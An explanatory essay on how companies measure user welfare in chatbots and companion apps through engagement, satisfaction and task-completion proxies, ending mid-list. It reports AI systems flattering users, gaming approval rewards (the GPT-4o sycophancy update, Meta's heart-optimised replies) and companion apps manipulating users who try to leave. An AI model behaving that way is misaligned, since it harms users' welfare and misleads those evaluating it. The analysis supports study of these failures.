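# Proxy metrics of user welfare in deployed AI systems and the groups they miss

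## What is user welfare, and why do companies measure something else?

User welfare is how well a user's life goes for that user, including effects that appear after a session with a product ends. Companies that run chatbots, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) and companion apps (chatbots that play a friend or partner) cannot observe it. They instead record whether a person came back, whether they liked an answer, and whether a task got done. Each of these is a proxy metric, an easily recorded quantity that stands in for one that is hard to record. Companies use proxy metrics to decide which version of a model to release, and some also train the model on them. A good score may therefore shape what millions of people use, whether or not it means they are better off.

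### What makes a life go well

Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three kinds, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes. Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that it is getting what one wants. Some of them give priority to desires about the shape of one's whole life, and others count only what a person would want if fully informed. Objective list theorists hold that certain goods, such as friendship, knowledge or health, make a life better even where they are neither pleasures nor satisfied desires.

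A hypothetical widower talks to a companion app for three hours every evening. He enjoys it more than anything else in his day. When he thinks about the coming years, he wants to spend his evenings with other people, but the app leaves him no time to arrange that. He sleeps less than he used to and has let two friendships lapse. From the same facts, a hedonist may well conclude that his life is going better, while a desire theorist who gives priority to his plans for his life will conclude that it is going worse, as will anyone whose list of goods includes friendship and health.

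Economists took up the desire view because pleasure and pain are hard to measure and harder to compare between people, whereas choices are visible and seem to reveal what people prefer. A company that counts returning users as satisfied customers reasons in much the same way. A case devised by the philosopher Derek Parfit, and retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows the weakness in this reasoning. A free and plentiful drug gives no pleasure, but it creates a strong desire for itself every morning, and going without it causes severe suffering. Someone who takes it satisfies a strong desire every day. Few people would call that a good reason to start taking the drug, but it would score very well on a measure of how many users return each day.

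### Benefit as a comparison

Even a perfect reading of a user's welfare would not show what the system had contributed to it. Benefit, as the word is used here, is a difference:

benefit = the user's welfare with the system − what it would have been without the system

The definition follows what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account. In its standard form, which Carlson (2018) states in order to criticise it, an event benefits a person overall if and only if she would have been worse off on balance had it not occurred. One difficulty is that if a rival chatbot would have given the same good answer a minute later, the account implies that the first chatbot provided almost no benefit, though its answer plainly helped. For measurement, this is mainly a reason to state which alternative the chatbot is being compared with, whether that is a rival product, a search engine, a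 friend, or nothing.

A usage log contains, at best, traces of the first term. The app may do the widower good if he would otherwise have sat alone and miserable, but harm if he would have gone to his sister's for dinner. Either way, the log shows the same login at seven and the same three hours of messages. Researchers who study recommendation software face the same problem. In real settings, according to *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), nobody can observe what the user would have experienced without the recommender. The study instead uses simulated travellers, whose outcomes researchers can compute both with and without a recommendation.

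Comparing people who use a feature with people who do not doesn't help much either. In *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a textbook on online experiments, Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020) give an example from Microsoft's Office 365, where subscribers who see more error messages and suffer more crashes are less likely to cancel. This is because heavy users run into more of these problems and are also the least likely to leave. Similarly, if frequent users of a chatbot turned out to be happier or unhappier than others, the chatbot might not be the cause.

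### Three families of proxy

The metrics that companies record instead fall into three families.

- Engagement metrics measure how much or how often people use a product: daily return, session length, the number of messages.
- Satisfaction metrics measure approval. A user may state it, with a thumbs-up or in a survey, or the company may infer it from what the user writes next.
- Task-completion metrics measure whether the system carried out a request, according to a fixed rule, a second model that acts as judge, or the user's own report.

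Each of these three metrics has some connection to an account of welfare. Approval often accompanies pleasure, and completing a task satisfies at least the desire the user typed in. None directly measures friendship, health or lasting knowledge.

Proxy metrics are attractive because a company that changes its model every few weeks needs a quick, inexpensive way to score each candidate. Kohavi, Tang and Xu advise organisations to choose a deciding metric that they can measure within one or two weeks, is sensitive enough to show differences between versions, and predicts long-term goals. They call finding such a metric the hard part. Engagement costs almost nothing to record because software already logs clicks and visits. A study that asked users about their sleep, friends and work over a year would be expensive, and its results would describe a model that the company had since replaced.

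Companies usually use these metrics in A/B tests. A company randomly assigns users to version A or version B, keeps each person on the same version throughout the test, and compares the two groups' metrics. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, so a difference too large for chance to explain comes from the version. This solves the Office 365 problem. Kohavi, Tang and Xu describe a 2012 test in which Microsoft's search engine Bing gave advertisements a longer headline, which raised revenue by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States. They add that revenue alone would be a poor criterion because a company could raise it by filling the site with ads. Bing therefore weighs revenue against measures of user experience, including sessions per user.

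An A/B test compares what happens under one version of a product with what would have happened under another. Measuring benefit also requires a comparison with life without the product, which the test can't provide because both groups have it. Randomisation establishes that the version caused the change in the metric, but whether that change was good for anyone depends on what the metric measures.

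Tests also take time and users. At Meta, an engagement result takes seven days to read, and a typical experiment can resolve only a handful of the candidates that teams would like to compare, as Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) report in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*. They therefore built a further proxy, a score that predicts the result of the A/B test before any user sees the new version. Netflix has a related difficulty. The company cares about retention, whether subscribers stay, but most product changes affect retention too little for an ordinary test to detect. The number of users a test needs grows with the inverse square of the effect, so an effect half as large takes four times as many people. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, proposes to decide such tests on a weighted sum,

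Z = aP + (1 − a)Y

where P is the measured effect on a sensitive proxy such as engagement, Y is the measured effect on retention, and a lies between 0 and 1. The best value of a falls towards zero as the experiment grows, because a large enough test can detect the change in retention itself.

Neither term in that sum is user welfare. In the literature on experiments, a "proxy" stands in for a measure of business success, which Chou calls the north star, and researchers judge the proxy by how well it predicts that measure. A proxy can therefore accurately predict business success without showing whether users benefited.

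### From choosing a model to training one

A company can also use a metric as a reward signal, a score used in training to make a model more likely to produce replies that score highly. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used one metric for both purposes. Users of Meta's chatbot can press on a reply to add a heart, and they do so for about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a classifier on a million examples to estimate the probability that a reply would receive a heart.

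They first used the classifier to compare ten successive versions of the chatbot on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. The average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts recorded in A/B tests. They therefore recommend using the score, alongside checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety, to decide whether to release a new version. They then used the same classifier as a reward in training, together with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. The trained model received 9.7% more hearts from live users than the baseline when hearts had a small weight, and 28% more when the weight was three times as large. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and under heavy optimisation the model began to end its replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

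A company that ranks a few finished models on a flawed metric may pick the wrong one. Training on the metric makes the flaw matter more, because thousands of small updates strengthen whatever scores well, including replies that score well only because of the flaw. The evidence for hearts as a satisfaction metric came largely from an engagement metric. Han and colleagues preferred hearts to thumbs-up partly because hearts were more closely associated with retention. A rise of ten percentage points in a new user's share of hearts went with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. Han and colleagues call hearts a practical proxy and do not claim to optimise true satisfaction.

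### What OpenAI says it optimises for

All three families of measures appear in OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), written for the general public. OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about "whether you leave the product having done what you came for", which is task completion. It also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and takes this as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful. After withdrawing an update that had made the model too agreeable, OpenAI says it is improving how it measures long-term usefulness, and not only users' satisfaction with an answer in the moment.

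Much of this is sensible. OpenAI observes that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, and it repeated in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that it does not optimise for time spent. But the company still tracks how often users return, which is also an engagement metric. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), that daily and weekly return had become an important measure inside the company by April 2025. In October, an internal memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

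Return visits also don't show that ChatGPT helped people. Many of the people it helps will come back, but people also come back out of habit or loneliness, or because a wrong answer made them try again. The statement closes with a different test: whether OpenAI's staff would feel reassured if someone they loved turned to ChatGPT for support. This test is about welfare, and none of the metrics in the statement measures whether ChatGPT passes it.

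### How a proxy can fail a person

A proxy can mismeasure the welfare even of people whose behaviour the company has recorded. The company counts the widower's nightly visits as seven successes a week. Ratings can mismeasure welfare too, since two people who give the same rating may not have had equally good experiences.

A metric can also miss people even when its record of each user is accurate, because the company decides based on the mean over all users, and a small group barely affects that mean. Suppose a new version makes 97 out of 100 people better off by one point and three worse off by ten. The average rises by 0.67, and the company releases the version. Averaging can also keep an improvement from a small group. Li and colleagues warn that their own score could screen out a version that helps an underrepresented group but barely changes the total.

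Missing users are people who are affected by a system but whose experience never enters the data used to judge it. Someone who cannot operate the app with a screen reader may give up before sending a first message, and the widower's sister, who no longer hears from him, has no account.

Suresh and Guttag's *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019) lists six sources of harm, three of which resemble the failures above. Measurement bias arises when developers choose poor proxies for what they want to know, aggregation bias when they fit one model to populations that differ, and representation bias when their data contain too little of some group. The paper is about predictive models, but its reason for separating these failures, that they need different remedies, applies equally to metrics. In its example, an engineer finds that a smile detector misses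 more women's smiles than men's, and reduces the error by collecting more pictures of women. A colleague tries the same remedy on a program that underrates female job candidates, but it fails because the program learns from human ratings that were a poor proxy for ability. More data from the same source can add people who were missing. Separate results for each subgroup (users who share a trait such as a language or a health condition) can reveal problems that an average hides, if the company knows who belongs to the subgroup. Neither remedy would be enough for the widower, because more logs or a separate chart for widowers would only show more precisely how often he comes back.

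## What does an engagement score record, and when does it part from welfare?

Engagement scores differ in which logged events they count and over what period. *IceBreaker for Conversational Agents* (2026), on a feature that suggests opening messages to chatbot users, counts how many days a person was active in a seven-day window and the average number of sessions per user. *Sports Agent* (2026), on a chatbot for questions about sports data, uses day-7 retention, the share of users who return exactly seven days after their first visit. Companies also cite such counts publicly as signs of success. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* reports that weekly and daily active users both keep reaching all-time highs.

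What an engagement score shows depends on the period it covers. Someone who asks the same question four times in an afternoon because each answer was wrong will look highly engaged that day, but may have stopped using the system a week later. A higher score after an update may also have causes other than the update. Day-7 retention for the sports chatbot rose to 2.39 times its earlier level under a newer version, but the earlier figure comes from July 2026 and the later one from October, and nobody assigned users to the versions at random. Some users may have returned because of the sports calendar.

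### How Meta predicts a return visit

The evaluator that Li and colleagues built to predict the results of Meta's A/B tests has three stages.

The first is a classifier that estimates, from the conversation and the reply, the probability that the user will begin a new session within six hours of the end of the current one. The researchers trained it on logged replies, each labeled with whether the user returned in that time.

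The second is a fixed suite of 4,832 test cases taken from real conversations, each cut off at one of the user's messages. A judge model reads each full conversation and looks for the message where a strong and a weak assistant would probably differ most. Every candidate model answers the same cases, the classifier scores the answers, and the researchers compare the candidate's average with that of a control model. They leave out conversations with only one user message, because these offer no choice of where to cut. This also excludes anyone who got what they needed from a single reply and stopped.

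The third stage, calibration, converts the difference in scores into a predicted change in engagement over seven days:

predicted change = d(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + b₄x₄)

Each x is something the company knows about the two models before launch, each b is a weight fitted to earlier A/B tests, and d adjusts for the length of the test. One x is the difference in classifier scores. Another is the difference in capability tier, which shows whether the candidate is more capable than the control, less capable, or about the same.

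Li and colleagues audited the evaluator on 489 comparisons from 27 experiments. Some of the older experiments had helped them to build the formula, so the best evidence is the last 113 comparisons, from eight experiments that ran after they had fixed it. The evaluator calls a change up or down only when its margin of error excludes zero. To grade the calls, the researchers used F1, which combines precision (the share of calls that were right) with recall (the share of real changes that the evaluator called correctly). With C correct calls, P calls in all, and O statistically significant changes in the A/B tests,

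F1 = 2C / (P + O)

The evaluator made 75 calls, 58 of them correct, and the A/B tests found 68 significant changes, so F1 was 116/143, or 81.1%. The other 17 calls concerned differences that the tests could not distinguish from zero, not significant changes in the opposite direction. The uncalibrated classifier score reached an F1 of only 34.3%, and 31 of its 72 calls had the wrong direction.

Most of that gap comes from the tier term. When the candidate and the control were in different tiers, F1 was 97.1% with calibration and 3.0% without it. When they were in the same tier, the figures were 66.7% and 63.0%, too uncertain a difference to establish a gain. Yet Meta uses the evaluator mainly to choose between training checkpoints and between system prompts (standing instructions to the model), and these choices are mostly within one tier. The audit therefore supports the whole formula as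 a predictor of whether engagement rises or falls in one product. It doesn't separately validate the classifier or the choice of a six-hour return as the target.

In an earlier batch of experiments, the raw score was wrong in all 22 comparisons between tiers. The classifier predicted that the candidates' replies would bring more people back within six hours, but engagement over the week fell. The classifier may have been inaccurate on replies unlike those in its training data. It is also possible that quick returns reflect different behavior from use over a week, in which case one engagement metric would be a poor guide even to another.

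Li and colleagues state that "engagement is not user welfare". They warn that a company that tunes a model towards their score may reward needlessly long interaction, and that the six-hour label is the same whether a person returns because the assistant was useful or because it was not. They make no claims about subgroups, since they did not divide their data by language, place or type of user. They want companies to use the score only to choose candidates for A/B tests, and to base launch decisions on randomised experiments and human review. But the experiments in their audit also measure engagement. If a change keeps people talking without helping them, the score and the experiment may both show an improvement, and only human review or another metric could prevent the launch.

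Some developers go further and train on engagement. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 generations of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Their stated goal was to raise engagement. Total engagement across many users can't be used directly to score a single reply, so they trained reward models, mainly on annotators' rankings of how engaging replies were. They also selected training examples using two predictions about users, including whether a person would continue the conversation within ten minutes. In seven-day A/B tests, seven of the eight models released after launch raised engagement, by up to 8.8% on a measure of breadth and 19.4% on one of depth. Nie and colleagues also tested safety and how well the model kept to its character. They treat continuing within ten minutes as a sign that the content is engaging and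 satisfactory, which it may often be.

### Worse results, more searches

Search engineers faced the same ambiguity long before chatbots. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at Bing in which a bug gave some users very poor results. Queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. Bing's executives had set long-term goals for the company's share of all queries and its revenue per search, so the bug looked like a large success by the closest available measures.

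The explanation is that people who did not find what they wanted searched again, and the advertisements looked better beside the bad results. Kohavi and colleagues broke the number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

An A/B test fixes the number of users, because the company decides how many go into each group. The number of queries per session is ambiguous. More queries may mean that a person is struggling, while fewer may mean either that they found the answer quickly or that they gave up. Kohavi and colleagues therefore recommend trying to raise sessions per user, reasoning that satisfied users will come more often. Queries per session should go down, as long as people still complete their tasks.

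This repair assumes that a person who comes back has chosen to, and that the choice reflects what is good for them.

### A user with two sets of preferences

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) ask what happens when that assumption fails. They compare an online platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host may refill the bowl, although the guest was hoping someone would take it away. In their model, the platform tries to make its users happy, not to exploit them, but it can observe only how long they stay.

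The model splits the user into an impulsive self and a considered self. The user sees a series of items, such as posts or videos. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user goes on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the considered self decides whether to stay. After each item, the considered self remains interested with probability q. While the interest lasts, an item is worth v on average; afterwards it is worth nothing. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing. If the user visits at all, the expected results are

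session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the time while the considered self is still interested. The second covers the time after that, when the user would like to leave but keeps going. Net value is closely related to benefit because it subtracts what the person would have had otherwise.

Suppose that v = 2 and W = 1. The table compares three kinds of content.

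| Content | p | q | Session length (items) | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Harder to put down | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.875 | 8 | 8 |

Two changes to an AI system can each lengthen a user's session from five items to eight, even if one makes the user better off and the other makes them worse off. An A/B test on session length would score the two changes equally.

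If the platform keeps raising p from the starting point, sessions lengthen until p reaches 5/6, where the user sees ten items and gains nothing on balance. Beyond that point the user, on reflection, expects a visit to do more harm than good and stops coming. In the company's records, engagement climbs steadily and then drops to zero, much as it would if a heavy user suddenly deleted their account.

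More compelling content can increase welfare in the model. Suppose that items that are harder to put down are also worth more, so that v = 2 + 0.8p. Net value then rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, and falls back to 5 at p = 0.75, while sessions lengthen throughout. Engagement and welfare therefore rise together only up to p = 0.5, and session length alone doesn't reveal where welfare starts to fall.

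Kleinberg and colleagues wrote about content feeds, but their model could also apply to a chatbot, with its replies as the items. A reply that ends on a teasing question could raise p. The model also makes a judgement about welfare by treating the considered self's preferences as the real ones. A hedonist could object that someone who keeps going may be enjoying every minute. Experiments can test whether people enjoy what they keep going back to.

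### Wanting and liking

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure of an experience, from wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but people can come to want something more while liking it less. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether this happens with chatbots that behave like friends. The researchers, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, altered an open model's internal activity by set amounts to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm, humorous and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

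Liking was highest at the start. In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a scale of 0 to 100, than the versions that avoided a relationship, but by the twentieth session the gap was four points. Wanting grew over the month. The researchers measured it by asking people each week how sad they felt when the conversations ended, and this sadness was about six points higher and grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. People who used these versions also reported a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future, though they did not rate the chatbot as more helpful.

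None of this detectably improved participants' health. The two groups differed by 0.00 standard deviations on a combined scale of emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) and by 0.04 on one of social health (loneliness and social connection). This comparison was between two kinds of chatbot. To approximate not using one, Kirk and colleagues also followed people who had a single conversation and then none for a month. Participants who discussed personal and emotional topics every weekday ended up with no better emotional health than this group. This second comparison is weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies.

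Wanting and liking moved together for many participants, with both rising in 45.2% and both falling in 18.1%. But 23.0% wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern that Kirk and colleagues regard as a possible sign of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person showed this pattern. Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. The schedule also fixed how often they used it, so the study measured what they felt and intended but not how much they would have used it by choice. If wanting the chatbot more does bring people back, a count of return visits would include the 23.0% along with those who increasingly enjoyed it.

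### Keeping people after they say goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, measured use directly, at the moment a person tries to leave. They first tested six companion apps. A language model played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then sent a scripted farewell, 200 times per app. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies to the farewell were manipulative by the researchers' definition, ranging from 13.5% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz. Some of these replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon or would hurt the chatbot by going, and others hinted at something worth staying for. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness product run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies.

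The researchers then tried such replies on 1,161 adults, who had each talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes. After a polite goodbye from the chatbot, people sent 0.23 further messages on average and stayed for 16 seconds. When it teased them with "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they sent 3.60 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. Curiosity explained part of this increase. Anger played a part with the more forceful replies, such as one in which the chatbot grabs the user by the arm, because people wrote back to protest. Enjoyment did not explain the increase for any reply. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, those who got the teasing reply were more curious than those who got the plain goodbye, but did not expect to enjoy further conversation any more than the others did.

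De Freitas and colleagues found that about three quarters of the people who kept writing repeated that they were leaving. One wrote, "You can't stop me." An engagement metric counts that message like any other, as would a classifier that predicts whether the user continues within ten minutes.

Each participant lost less than a minute and a half. They had also said goodbye because the experimenters told them to, so the study can't show how often the trick works on someone who has a real reason to leave. It does show that a company can multiply one engagement metric without offering anything that people expect to enjoy.

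*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found similar hints in uncontrolled use. It studied chat logs from people caught in delusional spirals, conversations in which false beliefs build up over many messages. After a message of romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. After a message in which the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience, it was over 50% longer. These are correlations, and people who were already absorbed may have prompted such messages. Even so, a company that looked only for what prolongs conversation would rank both kinds of message near the top.

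### What long-run retention adds

Engagement is still some evidence of benefit, because people have other things to do and most will eventually drop a product that gives them nothing. De Freitas and colleagues note that companion apps have sessions as long as those of games but lose many users over time.

People may also use a system more because it helps them more. *MATRI* (2026) describes a randomised comparison of two versions of a maternal health assistant, one of which looks up reference passages before it answers. Roughly similar numbers of people started using each version, but active users of the one that looks up passages sent an average of 5.3 messages, against 3.6 for the other, excluding greetings and bare acknowledgements. More of them also came back on later days. Better answers are a plausible reason for the difference, although some of the extra messages may have come from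 people who had to ask again.

The two-selves model gives some theoretical support for using retention as a proxy for welfare. In this model, the considered self decides whether to visit, and stays away if a visit would do more harm than good. A user who keeps returning must therefore expect to gain something, or at least to lose nothing. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the time spent once a visit has begun, so a measure of return visits over months should be harder to inflate than a count of minutes or messages. OpenAI relies on a similar idea when it treats return visits as a sign of usefulness.

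How much a return visit indicates about a user's welfare depends on whether the user chose it deliberately. A notification or a habit can bring a person back on impulse, and the participants in Kirk's study intended to seek more AI companionship after a month that had not measurably improved their health. Even a deliberate visit shows only that the user expects to be no worse off for it. The users in the last two rows of the table both come back, although one gains four times as much as the other.

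Retention would also reveal some manipulative designs and miss others. De Freitas and colleagues showed each of a further 1,137 people one of the chatbot's replies to a goodbye and asked how likely they would be to stop using the app. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average was 46 after a neutral reply and 74 after a reply in which the chatbot grabs the user's arm. After "one more thing", the reply that had kept people longest, the average was 43, which was not statistically different from the average for the neutral reply. Participants were reporting intentions about an imaginary app, but the results suggest that a company could use the most effective trick without seeing its retention fall.

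Some people also leave because the product worked. A person who wanted help with one difficult conversation may have no reason to return, and in a service for older adults, fewer interactions can be a sign of success. A rise in return visits is no more reliable. Daily return was one reason OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that it soon withdrew as too agreeable. A company has good reason to look for a fault when retention falls, but it still has to find out why people came back when retention rises.

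To learn whether users benefit, a platform needs something other than a record of use. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), written after a workshop with people from seven large content platforms, concluded that non-engagement signals have "much unrealized potential" for platforms and for society. The barriers it lists are technical and include the quantity and quality of the data, since nearly every user leaves a record of visits but far fewer say what they thought of them.

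## What does a satisfaction score record?

A satisfaction metric records a user's approval at one moment, whether the user states it or a company infers it. That moment is usually soon after the reply, when the user may have read some advice but has not yet acted on it.

### Thumbs, surveys and side-by-side choices

ChatGPT and Anthropic's chatbot Claude both let users rate a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The rating takes one click but doesn't include a reason. A thumbs-up may mean that a recipe worked, that the reply was kind, or that the chatbot took the user's side in an argument.

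A survey can collect more detail. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses ratings from 90 people in China who planned meals, gifts, trips or courses of study with an assistant. They scored each of the assistant's replies from 1 to 5 and could give reasons for low scores. The researchers count a 4 or 5 as satisfied.

In a side-by-side comparison, the company shows a user two replies to the same message and asks which is better. To turn many such choices into a score for each reply, developers often use the Bradley–Terry model,

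probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

where a and b are the two scores. If A scores one point more than B, users should choose it about 73% of the time. Only the difference between the scores matters, so the probability stays the same if both fall by ten points. A comparison therefore always produces a winner, even when both replies would leave the user worse off than no reply at all.

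### Inferring satisfaction from the next message

Since many people give no rating, companies also look for approval in the conversation itself. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's Interaction Quality classifier, which uses a language model to label an interaction Good, Bad or Unknown. The label is based on signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in the user's next message, with up to ten earlier messages as context. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, applied the classifier to about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, from a sample that excludes several groups of users, such as people who were not logged in. They published the instructions for their other classifiers but not for this one.

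Good interactions were about three times as common as Bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by the following summer. The ratio was over seven for self-expression, which covers chitchat, personal reflection and role play, 2.7 for technical help, and 1.7 for creating and analysing images and other media. Requests for information or advice had a higher ratio than requests to produce something.

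A user who wants ChatGPT to change a picture has to write what is wrong with it, but a user chatting for company may write warmly even if the replies are poor. These ratios therefore don't show that ChatGPT is better at conversation than at making images.

The ratio also leaves out everyone in the Unknown group. Suppose 100 people make a request under each of two topics. Under the first, 14 express satisfaction, 2 express annoyance and 84 give no sign of either. Under the second, 34 express satisfaction, 20 express annoyance and 46 give no sign of either. The ratio is 7 for the first topic and 1.7 for the second, although more than twice as many people expressed satisfaction under the second.

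The classifier has nothing to read when a person sends no next message, whether they got the right answer, gave up, or believed a wrong answer. The ratio understates satisfaction if pleased users tend to leave quietly while annoyed ones write back to correct the chatbot, and overstates it if annoyed users are the ones who leave. The ratio alone can't show which happens more often.

Chatterji and colleagues checked the classifier against human judgement and against users' own thumbs, and describe both checks in an appendix. They report that the classifier and direct feedback from users agree on one of the main results, the higher quality of replies to requests for information or advice. The human check was less reassuring. According to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a commentary on the paper, it used 149 public conversations, and the people who labelled them agreed with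 one another at a kappa of only 0.13. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. If two people would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.13 means they agree about 57% of the time. Kappa was 0.46 for the topic of a conversation, which is much easier to judge.

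The averages may still contain information. Random labelling errors reduce the differences between topics, so they could not alone produce a gap as wide as the one between 7 and 1.7. But a systematic error could produce such a gap, for instance if the classifier mistook ordinary politeness for satisfaction.

Satisfaction is even harder to judge without the user's next message. Wang and colleagues gave language models a conversation and the assistant's latest reply, and asked them to predict the user's rating. Across 6,474 replies, the predictions of five general-purpose models correlated with the real ratings at between 0.13 and 0.21, so even the best accounted for only about 4% of the variation. A model that also had a summary of the user's past ratings and preferences reached 0.36, or about 13%. Simply reusing an earlier rating from the same person reached 0.33, so much of the improvement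 may come from knowing how generously each person rates.

A model can also score the same conversation differently each time. In *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026) had three language models repeatedly assess the same call-centre conversations on 213 measures of the caller's state. Only 31 measures met their standards for reliability. Some of the others varied too much to describe one caller but were steady when averaged, and the researchers still consider these useful for studying general patterns. A company could therefore get a steady average from a classifier that can't identify which users are unhappy. That average may still be wrong, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

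### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, using approval both to train the new version and to decide whether to release it. The company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries add employees' recollections.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including changes to memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

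OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An invented example shows how an added signal can do this. Suppose that the training adds up two scores,

total reward = primary score + w × thumbs score

and that a candid reply scores 0.8 on the first and 0.6 on the second, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. The candid reply has the higher total as long as the weight w is below 2/3. Above that, training pushes the model towards flattery, even though the primary signal still favours candour.

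Engineers made many versions of the update and ran A/B tests on the few that scored highest for intelligence and safety. In such tests OpenAI compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. HH did well on both satisfaction and engagement, but these results were not independent evidence of benefit, since flattery may raise both.

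OpenAI also has experienced staff try each model by hand before launch, which it calls a vibe check. Some of them said that HH felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a clearer warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which found HH too eager to validate users and prolong conversations. Three employees said that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy that could have resolved these concerns, and the company relied on the positive signals from users instead.

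OpenAI began releasing the ChatGPT update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users began complaining at once. When one user jokingly proposed a café that would serve soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

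The accounts differ on the cause. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams inside OpenAI found that the training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI itself thinks that user feedback probably amplified the problem but that each of the combined changes may have contributed.

Accounts also differ on how far the rollback fixed ChatGPT's sycophancy. OpenAI called the restored version more balanced, but that version, known internally as GG, was one of the updates that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described as too sycophantic. ChatGPT's ratio of Good to Bad interactions rose over a period that includes these updates, so some of the rise may reflect flattery rather than better answers.

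Neither account explains why people in the A/B test liked a model that others found absurd. One possibility is that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down usually reflects a single exchange, and a compliment that pleases someone once may annoy them by the twentieth time. Another is that the people who complained were unusual, in which case their views would barely affect an average. Their complaints also included reasons, which a thumbs-down does not record.

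OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight, add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates and their known limitations. These changes make it easier for staff to overrule a high approval score. OpenAI said it would improve its A/B tests too, but it did not name a metric that would have exposed the problem.

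### Approval of conversations that may mislead

Researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions have compared users' approval with signs that a conversation might work against them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) call people situationally disempowered to the extent that they hold false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that are not authentically their own, or act against their values. Chat logs rarely reveal what someone's values are. The researchers therefore looked for disempowerment potential, meaning signs that a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes:

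- Reality distortion potential: the conversation could give the user false beliefs, as when a chatbot confirms that the government is plotting against them.
- Value judgement distortion potential: the user leaves moral judgements to the chatbot, for instance by asking it to rule on whether a partner is a bad person.
- Action distortion potential: the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on their values, for instance by sending a partner a message that the chatbot wrote.

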